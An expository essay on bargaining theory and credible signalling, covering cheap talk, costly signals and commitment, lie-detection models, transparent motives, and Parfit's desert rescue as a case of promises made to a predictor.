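# Transparent Intentions and Credible Signalling in Bargaining

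## How signals are believed when intentions are hidden

People bargain when they would all gain from an agreement but want different ones. If a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the owner would accept as little as $15,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Which price they reach depends on what each expects the other to accept. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that if both sides know the limits of the range, then wherever they settle, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knew it. The range alone doesn't determine the price, so bargainers promise, demand, threaten and describe their circumstances to shift the other side's expectations. These moves work only if the other side believes them.

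The theory of credible signalling is about when a listener should believe a signal, which is anything one party says or does that another can observe and draw a conclusion from. Most of the theory comes from economics, and it assumes that the listener sees the signal but not the thinking behind it. That assumption can fail, because some listeners can detect lies, some can predict the other party's choice before it is made, and some computer programs can read the code of the program they are dealing with. Each of these abilities changes which promises and demands should be believed, and the case of hidden intentions is the baseline for measuring those changes.

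### What a signal can be about

A seller who says "I won't take less than $18,000" could mean one of three things. She may be reporting the price below which she would rather keep the house. This is her type, which is what economists call a private fact about a party that affects the bargain. It was fixed before she spoke, and the buyer's beliefs can't change it. She may instead mean that she intends to refuse $17,000 if the buyer offers it, although she would gain by accepting. She can change that intention until the offer arrives, perhaps because of how he reacts to the announcement. Or she may mean that she has already sent a letter refusing $17,000. That act is as fixed as her type, but she chose it, perhaps with this conversation in mind.

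Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) has a model in which a sender learns a fact, sends a message and takes a separate action. The receiver sees the message but not the action. An experiment described below found that it matters a good deal whether the hidden action comes just before or just after the message, although in theory it should hardly matter, since the receiver cannot see the action either way.

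### Shared interest, cost and fixed conduct

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still carry information if the speaker and listener want that information used in the same way. Their example is a job applicant who would enjoy a demanding post if she is able and would be miserable in it if she is not. The firm also wants her in that post only if she is able. It believes what she says about her ability because a lie would land her in the wrong job.

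In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) looked at millions of online bargains and found that items listed at exact multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Choosing a round number costs nothing, but it can work as a signal because sellers differ in what they want. A seller in a hurry is glad for buyers to know it, while a patient seller would rather wait for a higher offer than seem hurried.

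When two parties' interests overlap only in part, vague claims can be credible even if exact ones are not. Suppose a contractor's skill lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the client will set pay and workload by his best estimate of it. The contractor wants the client to overestimate his skill by exactly 0.1, since a higher estimate would bring work he cannot do, and he dislikes a miss in either direction equally. The client cannot rely on exact claims, because if he marks every claim down by some amount, the contractor adds that amount back on. But he can rely on two coarse messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". He estimates 0.15, the middle of the range, when he hears the lower message and 0.65 when he hears the upper one. A contractor at exactly 0.3 would like to be rated 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so he does not care which message he sends.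 Everybody below him prefers the lower message and everybody above him the upper. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) sets out the general model, which he and Vincent Crawford published in 1982. In its leading cases, the messages can be finer when the two parties' interests are closer.

Cheap talk cannot distinguish between types of speaker when they all want the listener to believe the same thing. For example, a rich buyer gains as much as a poor one from saying "Sixteen thousand is all I have", so the claim doesn't reveal which type is speaking. Even where cheap talk could convey information, it may still fail to. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party would do better by changing only its own. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. The speaker has no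 reason to send informative messages if they will be ignored, and the listener has no reason to pay attention to uninformative ones.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers a case where everyone wants to make the same claim. Employers can see workers' education but not their ability. If study is harder for less able workers, some level of schooling may be worthwhile only for the able, so employers can infer ability from it. The same reasoning applies to warranties. Suppose a sound machine breaks down 5 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent, each repair costs the seller $1,000, and buyers pay $400 more for a machine they believe is sound, leaving aside what the repairs are worth to them. A warranty costs the seller of a sound machine $50 on average, so he gains $350 by offering it. It costs the seller of a poor machine $500, so he would lose $100. Since only the seller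 of a sound machine gains by offering a warranty, buyers can take the offer as evidence that the machine is sound.

The signal is informative because the two sellers' costs differ. The buyer would learn nothing from a flat fee of $50, because both sellers would pay it. Sobel notes that signalling usually leaves every type but the lowest worse off than if the receiver could have seen the truth.

Shared interest and Spence's logic do little to help a bargainer convince the other side that she will do something she will not want to do when the time comes. Branislav Slantchev's lecture *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005) gives a Cold War example. NATO's doctrine was to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The French doubted this threat because, once the Soviets had invaded, the United States would have had no reason to start a nuclear war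 over Paris.

Schelling's remedy is to make the statement true. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Saying "sixteen thousand and not a dollar more" achieves little, since the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a commitment, which is anything that fixes a party's later conduct, even when that party would then gain by departing from it.

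The bet works only if the seller can see and understand it. Otherwise, the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. The bet must also be hard to undo because, as Schelling points out, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Commitment also goes wrong when both sides use it. Schelling imagines a culture in which "cross my heart" is absolutely binding and people bargain by post. If the buyer and seller each commit to a final price in letters that cross in the mail, and the two prices are incompatible, there is no sale.

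The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), divided the costly signals that governments send into tying hands and sinking costs, a distinction that also applies to ordinary bargains. A union leader ties her hands when she tells her members that she will resign if she signs for less than $2 an hour. She loses nothing by the pledge if the employer agrees to that wage, but she loses her job if she gives in. A union sinks a cost when it spends a month's dues on newspaper advertisements. The money is gone whether or not the union holds out, so spending it gives the union no further reason to hold out and only shows the employer that the union cares enough to spend it. Sinking costs reveals the sender's type, as in Spence's work, while tying hands changes what the sender will later want to do, which is Schelling's idea. Tying hands may also reveal a type,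 since a leader who expected to give in would be unlikely to make the pledge.

Real acts often combine the two kinds of signal. A state that mobilises its army pays for it whatever happens, and also raises its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. In Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), which models both effects, bluffing is possible in equilibrium, unlike in models with only one. Small gestures may add little credibility. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) reports experiments in which low-cost versions of both kinds of signal were no more credible than free ones, and credibility rose only when the cost was high.

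### When talk about plans is enough

Sometimes a bare statement of intention is credible without a bet or a sunk cost. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together, the town has several equally good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to the second one. In Farrell and Rabin's account, Roberto asks whether she would want him to believe this if it were true, and whether she would if it were false. She would want him to believe it only if it were true, since a false statement would leave her eating alone. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-signalling. A statement of intention raises a second question, because the listener's belief can change what the speaker will do. If Susan thinks Roberto believes her, she wants to go to the second restaurant because he will be there. Her statement is therefore also self-committing, meaning that being believed gives her a reason to do as she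 said.

A statement can have one property without the other. The best-known example comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which takes both of them, and hunting rabbits, which either can do alone. The first payoff in each cell belongs to Artemis, one of the hunters.

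| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to keep her word, because she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. The statement is therefore self-committing. But even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "stag" whatever she planned, so Aumann concluded that her statement conveys nothing. If q is the chance that Artemis really hunts stag, hunting stag gives Calliope an expected 9q and hunting rabbits gives her 8q + 7(1 − q), so Calliope should hunt stag only if q is above seven-eighths.

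Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but still suspected that talk would help the hunters coordinate considerably. Part of the disagreement is about when Artemis decides what to hunt. If she has already chosen rabbits, she says "stag" only to get Calliope to hunt it. But if she says it before deciding, and expects Calliope to believe her, she has every reason to hunt the stag herself.

Gary Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) tested both orders on students in Barcelona, who marked their intended move on an anonymous form. Three versions of the game differed in how risky it was to choose the stag, and one used the payoffs above multiplied by ten. In that version, senders announced the stag 89 times and kept to it 79 times, or 89 percent, just above the seven-eighths that a listener needs. Listeners chose it too 85 times. Across all three versions, both players chose the stag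 after 282 of 315 such announcements. Without messages, both chose it 16 percent of the time.

Charness then had senders choose their move before writing the message. They still announced stag in most rounds, but only 84 of those 147 announcements were true. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost throughout, two soon switched to rabbits, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages on the most conservative statistical test. Six groups is a small sample, but reporting a move already made was less effective than stating an intention, in a game where the listener could see neither the move nor the intention.

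Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann's argument. According to Charness's account of an earlier version, when both players sent messages, they announced the efficient move 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Charness used the same payoffs with one-way messages and got the efficient outcome in 84 percent of cases. Nobody has established how much of the difference comes from having a second speaker and how much from the pool of students. Aumann's argument looks right about a speaker who has already decided what to do, but too strong as a prediction of how people use such messages.

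### Why "I will cooperate" fails

Aumann's hunters at least had a good outcome that would hold once they reached it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither seeing the other's choice. Defecting is better for each whatever the other does, and yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With Ann's payoff first, these numbers fit:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
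|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose they play once and never meet again, and Ann says beforehand, "I will cooperate." The statement is not self-committing, because if Bob believes her and cooperates, she gets 4 by defecting and 3 by keeping her word. It is not self-signalling either, because Bob's cooperation is worth 3 more to her whatever she plans. Even if Bob were certain that Ann would cooperate, he would do better to defect, so convincing him is not enough. His choice would have to depend on hers, and this game provides no way for it to do so.

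Charness also ran this game, with different numbers, to check whether his students felt bound by what they had written. They did not: senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and kept that promise in 7 of those 71.

Across 37 other experiments run between 1958 and 1992, however, communication raised the rate of cooperation by roughly 40 percent, according to a review by David Sally cited in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010). The argument is about payoffs, which may include more than money, so this result does not refute it. Farrell and Rabin suggest that for moderate stakes many people want to cooperate if the other does, which makes the dilemma more like the stag hunt. Bachi and colleagues also offer the explanation that in a real conversation people may learn what the other is actually going to do. They can learn very little about that from a tick on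 an anonymous form.

### The demand game

The demand game is more useful for bargaining over a fixed sum. Ann and Bob each name a whole number from 0 to 10, again without seeing the other's choice. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. This is a whole-number version of a game John Nash published in 1953. Economists at the time mostly approached bargaining by asking what outcome would be fair, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005).

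All eleven ways of splitting the 10 are equilibria. If Bob names 3, for example, Ann gets 7 by naming 7, less by naming less, and nothing by naming more. Bob is in the same position against her 7. The same reasoning holds for every other pair of numbers that adds up to 10, including 10 and 0, where the party with 0 gets nothing whatever he names and so has no reason to change. If nobody randomises, there is only one other equilibrium, in which both name 10 and get nothing. This is a small example of Schelling's missing resting place. Apart from that last case, rational play rules out totals above or below 10, but it doesn't determine who gets what.

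Now suppose Ann announces, before they choose, "I will name 9." If Bob believes her, his best reply is 1, and her best choice against 1 is 9, so the announcement is self-committing. It is not self-signalling. If Ann meant to name 5, she would still be happy for Bob to expect 9, because her 5 is safe if he names 1. If she were undecided, she would like it even better. She has reason to say 9 whatever she intends, so hearing it does not help Bob tell what her intention is.

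Bob's expected earnings support the same conclusion. Suppose he thinks Ann will name either 9 or 5, and let q be the chance of 9. Naming 1 earns him 1 in both cases. Naming 5 earns him 5 if she names 5 and nothing otherwise, or 5(1 − q) on average. He should therefore name 1 only if q is above four-fifths, and a statement Ann would make whatever she planned to name gives him no reason to change q. If Ann expects him to name 5, she would get nothing by naming 9, so she names 5 too, and Bob was right to ignore what she said.

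Bob could defer to whoever speaks first, since 9 and 1 is an equilibrium like the others. But if Bob also announces 9, the two messages "conflict and cancel", in Farrell and Rabin's phrase. More talk does not help the weaker party either. Rabin proved that, given enough rounds of talk, each player can expect, in any plausible equilibrium, at least what he would get in the other player's favourite one. This gives players some protection in many games, but here the other player's favourite is 10 to 0, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.

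Ann has no way to commit to naming 9 and show Bob that she has done so. A bet like the house buyer's would let her do both. It might also be enough if Bob could tell what she was really going to name, but that changes the game enough to need separate treatment.

### Opaque, translucent and transparent

A party is opaque if her counterpart cannot predict her at all, translucent if he can predict her with some error, and transparent if he can predict her reliably. Bachi and colleagues put these on a single scale using a probability p, here called the reading probability. In their model, each player picks a strategy, then learns the other's strategy with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. Each then acts as his own strategy prescribes for what he has learned. At p = 0 both players are opaque, so the game is the ordinary one and everything above holds. They are translucent when p is between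 0 and 1, and transparent when p = 1.

In this model, a player may fail to read the other but never misreads her. Ann is also translucent if her counterpart sometimes misreads her, which may be worse for her than not being read at all. What he reads also matters. He may see her beliefs about the house, her present plan, or her standing disposition to act in a certain way, and miss the other two.

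## Statements when lies can be detected

A machine's condition, a buyer's budget and a seller's lowest price are fixed before anyone speaks. A claim about such a private fact is therefore true or false when the speaker makes it, and a listener may be able to tell which. Suppose the listener catches a false claim with probability d, the lie-detection probability, and both sides know d. In some models, detection makes speakers lie less and listeners learn more, as one would expect, but in others the speaker lies more and the listener is no better off.

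### How far bare talk can go

Without a detector, the contractor who wants his client to overestimate his skill by 0.1 can credibly say only whether his skill is below or above 0.3. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in every equilibrium of their model, the speaker divides the scale into intervals, as here, and reveals only which one he falls in.

The bias, which is the gap between what the two parties want, limits the number of intervals. A contractor on the border between two intervals must like the client's estimates for both equally. If every skill level is equally likely, this makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias. The intervals above are 0.3 and 0.7 long because the bias is 0.1. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals, with borders at about 0.13 and 0.47. A bias of 0.2 allows at most two, and the lower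 one covers only the bottom tenth of the scale. At 0.25 the lower interval disappears, and the client learns nothing from what the contractor says.

The contractor gains nothing from his wish to exaggerate. The client allows for it, so the client's estimates are right on average, and the contractor's rating is less precise but on average no higher. Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the speaker learned his type.

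### Detection between parties who partly agree

In *Lies and Consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) added a lie detector to this model. When the contractor misstates his skill, the client learns with probability d that the claim is false, but does not learn his actual skill. True claims never set off the detector, and the contractor faces no penalty for lying itself.

Even a weak detector can make complete honesty an equilibrium. Balbuzanov's formula requires d to be only about 4 percent for a bias of 0.1, and 20 percent for a bias of 0.2. If the bias is above 0.25, no imperfect detector is enough.

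The client gets this result by overreacting to flags. If he catches a false claim of 0.5 or more, he rates the contractor 0, and if he catches one below 0.5, he rates him 1. Suppose a contractor with skill 0.5 wants a rating of 0.6, and his loss is the squared distance between the rating he gets and the one he wants. If he is honest, his loss is 0.01. If he claims 0.6, his loss is 0 when the lie succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, which averages 0.018 when d is 5 percent, so he tells the truth. The flag thus deters the small exaggerations that make exact claims worthless in ordinary cheap talk. The most tempting lies are claims near the middle of the scale, because from there the client can move the rating by only half the scale's length. The best of these lies gives the contractor an average loss of d(1 − d)/4, and the 4 percent minimum is the value of d at which this equals the 0.01 loss from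 honesty.

It can make sense for a client to give top marks to a contractor caught lying about having little skill. Balbuzanov gives the example of a lawyer who puts a witness on the stand after catching him pretending to know little, but drops one who pretended to know a lot. The client also has no better option, because a contractor with no skill would like a rating of 0.1, and if the worst he could get was 0, he would lose nothing by claiming 0.1.

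But when detection is almost perfect, high ratings for exposed liars give some contractors a reason to lie. Suppose d is 99 percent and the client now gives top marks only for false claims below 0.2, the arrangement that best protects honesty at such a high d. A contractor with a skill of 0.9 can claim 0.19 in the hope that the client catches him and gives him the rating he wants, 1. His average loss is about 0.007, less than he would lose by being honest. Full honesty is therefore impossible when d is between about 98.4 percent and 100 percent, and the client may do worse with a better detector. Balbuzanov shows that vague claims solve this problem. If contractors give a range, such as "between 0.19 and 0.95", and the client bases the rating on its lower end, the able contractor can't get caught lying by claiming that range, because it includes his true skill. Honesty is then possible at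 every d above the 4 percent minimum. Balbuzanov also suggests that a lie meant to be exposed might look different from one meant to mislead, in which case the client could punish it separately.

This shows that honesty is possible with a detector, but not that it will happen. Nobody lies in the honest equilibrium, so the client never learns from experience what a flag means, and in the model he can hold whatever beliefs keep contractors honest. The old two-message equilibrium also survives. If everyone below 0.3 says "zero" and everyone above it says "0.8", almost every statement is literally false, so the client learns nothing from a flag and has no reason to react to it.

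### A speaker who chooses how often to lie

The contractor and his client both want to avoid a wildly wrong rating, but a dealer may want to sell every machine she has, whatever its quality. Suppose 90 of her 300 machines are sound and 210 are poor, and a buyer will take one only if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With cheap talk alone she sells nothing, because she would call every machine sound and the buyer would still put the chance at 30%.

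Min and Ederer (2025, first circulated in 2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, assume that the speaker can commit to a messaging rule before she learns the facts, and that the listener knows the rule. A grading policy with a long public record comes close to this. The speaker cares about being caught lying only because it affects the listener's decision. If the dealer chooses the rule that sells the most machines, their formulas give the following results.

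| Lie-detection probability | Poor machines called sound | Of these, flagged | Sound machines called poor | Machines sold | Buyers' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 210 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 0 | 180 | 210 |
| 4/7 | 210 | 120 | 0 | 180 | 210 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 50 | 140 | 250 |

Without a detector, the seller calls all 90 sound machines sound, along with 90 of the 210 poor ones. A buyer who hears "sound" faces even odds and buys. If a detector exposed some of these lies, the remaining claims would be more credible than they need to be to persuade him, so she can lie more often and still sell. When each lie is detected with probability d, she calls a poor machine sound with probability 3/(7(1 − d)). A share 1 − d of these lies escapes detection, so she still sells 3/7 of the poor machines, or 90. Her total sales therefore stay at 60 percent of her stock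 for any d up to 4/7. Buyers make 210 correct decisions out of 300, as many as if they never bought anything, so a detector in this range is worth nothing to them. Min and Ederer point out that a listener should pay for better detection only if it takes him past the threshold, which is 4/7 here.

In general, if μ is the chance that the facts favour the speaker and t is the belief at which the listener acts, the threshold is 1 − μ(1 − t)/(t(1 − μ)). It is higher when the listener is harder to persuade.

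At 4/7 the dealer is already lying about every poor machine, so she can't offset further improvements in the detector by lying about more of them. Above that point she also starts calling some sound machines poor. At a d of 0.8, she does this to 50 of them. The detector exposes 40 of these lies, which shows buyers that those machines are sound, and misses the other 10. She also truthfully calls 10 poor machines poor, so a buyer who hears "poor" with no flag again faces even odds and buys. She therefore sells 10 poor machines under a true description, which the detector can never flag. In total she sells 140 machines, compared with 132 if she had called everything sound. But she still sells fewer as d rises, and with perfect detection she sells only the 90 sound ones.

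Some of these results depend on there being only two possible facts and two possible claims. If machines could be sound, worn or broken, exposing a lie would no longer reveal the truth, and Min and Ederer prove that with three or more possible facts even perfect detection changes neither side's payoff. A vague claim has the same effect. The dealer could say "it is either sound or poor" about all 90 sound machines and 90 of the poor ones, call the rest poor, and sell 180 without lying. Vagueness helped the client in Balbuzanov's model because it stopped able contractors from getting caught on purpose. Here it helps only the dealer, who shares no interest with the buyer. If the detector also flags true claims with a small enough probability r, and d is below the threshold, the dealer's sales rate falls to 0.6(1 − r), but buyers still gain nothing.

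Commitment matters more. Suppose the dealer's policy binds her only one time in three and she otherwise says whatever suits her. While d is below about 36 percent, buyers don't trust a claim that a machine is sound, even if the detector doesn't flag it. Her best plan is then to call sound machines poor and hope that the detector exposes the lie. As detection improves within this range, buyers' share of correct decisions rises from 70 percent to nearly 81 percent. Raising d to 36 percent makes buyers worse off, because the claim "sound" becomes just credible enough to sell poor machines again and their share of correct decisions falls back to 70 percent.

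Min and Ederer contrast their result with a cheap-talk model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which detection does reduce lying. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, also leave out commitment, and their detector gives false alarms. They found that detectors built to catch most lies encourage more honesty than those built to avoid false alarms, but their numerical results suggest that deceivers sometimes gain from an accurate detector. There is little evidence from outside these models. Min and Ederer cite a study in which fact-checking hardly changed how voters rated candidates. This finding fits their theory, but it could also arise because voters don't much care whether candidates lie.

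The detection probability may also depend on the listeners. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), listeners decide whether to pay for an inspection, and others may learn the result. Suppose a lone listener would inspect with probability one half. If there are two listeners and each learns what the other finds, each inspects with probability p = ½(1 − p), which gives p = ⅓, because an inspection is wasted if the other listener also pays for one. Adding the second listener therefore raises the chance that somebody inspects only from 50 to 56 percent, if the speaker's message stays the same.

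### False statements and false beliefs

Lie detectors test statements, but listeners want accurate beliefs. Sobel therefore defines lying and deception separately. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A statement is deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available statement would have. For example, if every referee calls every candidate outstanding and employers discount the praise, the recommendation letters contain lies but deceive nobody.

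True statements can also deceive. When d is 0.8 and the dealer truthfully calls a poor machine poor, the buyer is left thinking that it has an even chance of being sound. If she had lied and called it sound, he would have learned the truth from the detector four times in five, so by Sobel's standard the true statement, rather than the lie, is arguably deceptive.

In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) asked what happens if speakers face separate penalties for lying and for deceiving. In one example, a job applicant wants an employer to think highly of her. She knows her ability, but her credentials also reflect other things, such as luck. The lying penalty grows with the gap between her report and her credentials, and the deception penalty grows with the gap between her actual ability and the employer's estimate of it.

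Suppose that luck affects credentials as much as ability does and that the two penalties each have a weight of 1. By Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas, applicants then overstate their credentials by 0.62 standard deviations of ability on average, and their reports account for 72 percent of the variation in ability. Doubling the lying penalty cuts the overstatement to 0.28 but also lowers the share of variation explained to 62 percent. Doubling the deception penalty instead raises the overstatement to 0.71 and the share to 85 percent. The reports become more informative because a deception penalty gives applicants a reason to correct for luck, whereas a lying penalty ties their reports to credentials that partly reflect luck. The extra exaggeration does not harm the employer, who expects it and subtracts it. A bargainer who wants good information should therefore be careful about punishing every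 literal falsehood, at least where the available words describe the facts poorly.

### Knowing why the speaker says it

A listener may be unable to detect lies but know exactly what the speaker is after. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study speakers who want the same thing whatever the facts are, and whose listeners know it. ("Transparent" here describes only the speaker's motives. Her choices may still be hard to predict.)

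Their main example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and nothing if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure that it is good, and at exactly three-quarters he is indifferent. If he believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. But suppose it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and one third of the time when it isn't. A lawmaker who hears "second" is then exactly three-quarters sure, so he is willing to pass it half the time. That recommendation is then worth 1 to the think tank on average, the same as recommending the first reform, which he always passes. Making its favourite recommendation less informative therefore makes both recommendations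 credible, because the think tank has no reason to depart from the plan.

The think tank gets 1 this way, compared with 0 if it says nothing. If it could commit to this rule in advance, the lawmaker could pass the second reform whenever the think tank recommended it, and the think tank's average payoff would rise to 5/3. The lawmaker gains the same amount in both cases, because one time in three he learns for certain that the first reform is good.

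The dealer can't use this method, because she has only one thing to persuade the buyer of and no second-best outcome to offer. Nor can people haggling over a single price. People can communicate more when they have several things to discuss. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, showed that an expert with known motives can credibly compare one dimension with another. For example, a seller who is equally happy to sell any of her products can tell a buyer which is best.

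Li and Madarász (2008) found in *When mandatory disclosure hurts* that in many cases a listener and an adviser both do better if the adviser's bias stays hidden. The contractor's case shows how. Suppose he is equally likely to want a rating 0.3 too high, because he likes demanding work, or 0.3 too low, because he likes an easy life. If the client knows which, talk is useless because the bias exceeds 0.25. If he doesn't, there is an equilibrium in which he estimates 0.66 when he hears "high" and 0.34 when he hears "low". The ambitious contractor says "high" if his skill is above 0.2, and the easygoing one only if it is above 0.8. The client can't discount "high" completely, because it may come from the easygoing contractor, who is biased toward a low rating. Hiding the bias cuts the client's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.058 and the contractor's average loss from 0.173 to 0.090.

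Disclosure can also change how listeners interpret silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers advisers who may have nothing to report. If the listener knows that an adviser would like him to aim high, he takes silence as a sign of bad news and aims too low when the adviser was uninformed. This harm outweighs the benefit of disclosure when the adviser's bias is small.

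These models take the adviser's bias as given, but advisers can often choose whether to have one. Doctors, for instance, can turn down gifts from drug companies. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest tended to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. A disclosure rule may therefore improve advice by changing what advisers want, even if it would make communication worse when interests are fixed.

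## Promises to someone who can predict your choice

A promise concerns something the speaker has not done yet, unlike a claim about a machine's condition. If a man says "I'll pay you when we get home", no one can yet check whether he will pay, and a lie detector can reveal at most what he now believes or plans. Without a detector, his promise is as weak as Ann's "I will cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The promise can still work if the listener is a predictor, someone who forecasts his choice and acts on the forecast before he chooses.

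### A ride out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers her a large reward for rescuing him, but he can't pay until he gets home. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

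Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him. Once he is home, paying will only leave him $1,000 poorer, so if he always does what is best for him from then on, he will keep the money. He knows this, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. The driver sees that he is lying and leaves him there. He loses a rescue worth $1,000,000 to him because he would not have paid $1,000 afterwards, and she loses a fare she wanted.

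A straightforward maximiser picks, at each moment, the act with the best expected result from then on. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) sets out what the story must assume for such an agent to fail. The traveller must care only about getting home and keeping his money, so that guilt and gratitude don't count. He must have no way to bind himself to pay, and the driver must have no way to make a refusal cost him $1,000 or more. If breaking his word would upset him more than losing $1,000, he would pay out of self-interest and there would be no puzzle.

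David Hume described a similar failure in the eighteenth century. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by harvesting together, but whoever gets help first will have no selfish reason to return it. Each foresees this, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. In the philosopher John Broome's version, a shepherd meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. The shepherd and the wolf would both do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his best lamb. Once the flock is safe, however, the shepherd has no reason to give up the lamb. The wolf can tell that he doesn't intend to, so it attacks.

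### What the driver needs to know

These cases have the same structure but differ in what the other party can detect. Parfit's traveller gives away his beliefs, since lying means saying what one believes to be false. The philosopher David Gauthier, who retold Hume's story, assumed that people are directly aware of each other's standing dispositions. Broome's wolf can detect intentions.

Greene argues that accounts defining transparency in terms of beliefs, intentions or dispositions mistake a means of predicting behaviour for transparency itself. The driver wants her $1,000, so she has reason to stop for the traveller if she expects him to pay when he gets home, even if he believes that he won't. If she expects him to change his mind once he is home, she has no reason to stop, even if he believes that he will pay. Similarly, the shepherd's intention to hand over a lamb may lapse once the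 wolf has let the flock through, and a farmer's disposition to return help may not last until the second harvest. In each case, a straightforward maximiser loses out because someone can reliably predict what he will do. Greene therefore defines transparency as susceptibility to reliable prediction. A predictor is reliable if, when an act will occur, there is a high chance that she forecasts it.

This seems right about what the driver wants, but she can still learn a lot from travellers' present intentions. Suppose she can read them perfectly. Of 100 stranded travellers, 50 intend to pay, and 45 of those would still pay on reaching home. Of the 50 who don't intend to pay, 5 would change their minds and pay. If she picks up exactly those who intend to pay, she rescues 45 of the 50 who would pay and 5 of the 50 who would not. Her predictions are right 90 percent of the time because nine in ten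 travellers act as they intended. If she also misreads one intention in ten, her accuracy falls to 82 percent. If everyone reconsidered at home and did whatever was then best for them, she would learn nothing from their intentions, however well she read them.

Greene's objection is weakest against Gauthier. A traveller's lasting disposition to pay on reaching home is hard to distinguish from the fact that he would pay, so a driver who could see the disposition could already predict his choice. The objection is stronger against lie detectors, because a traveller who has never thought about what he will want at home can pass the test by sincerely saying he will pay, then refuse.

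The promise itself may not matter to a good enough predictor, who could inspect a sleeping traveller and decide whether to wake him. Asking for a promise helps a less able predictor because it makes the traveller think about what he will do, and she can then look for signs such as a blush. If he dislikes breaking his word, promising also makes him more likely to pay, which the predictor can take into account.

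### How accurate she has to be

Greene supposes that the driver rescues 90 percent of those who would pay and 10 percent of those who would not. A payer gains $999,000 if she rescues him and nothing otherwise, so his expected gain is 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100. A non-payer's expected gain is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

More generally, let B be the benefit of rescue, c the payment, and a the probability that the driver predicts correctly, assumed to be the same for both kinds of traveller. Payers expect to gain a(B − c) and non-payers (1 − a)B, so payers do better whenever a is greater than B/(2B − c), which is about 50.03 percent here.

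| Driver's accuracy | Payers expect | Non-payers expect | Highest payment at which payers still do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $499,500 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $599,400 | $400,000 | $333,333 |
| 75% | $749,250 | $250,000 | $666,667 |
| 90% | $899,100 | $100,000 | $888,889 |
| 99% | $989,010 | $10,000 | $989,899 |

The driver needs so little skill because the payment is tiny compared with the benefit of being rescued. If the payment were $500,000, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for payers to do better than non-payers. She can also be wrong about one kind of traveller much more often than the other. If she rescues 90 percent of payers, they still do better as long as she rescues fewer than about 89.9 percent of non-payers. A driver who picks up nearly everyone can therefore still give travellers a slight reason to be payers.

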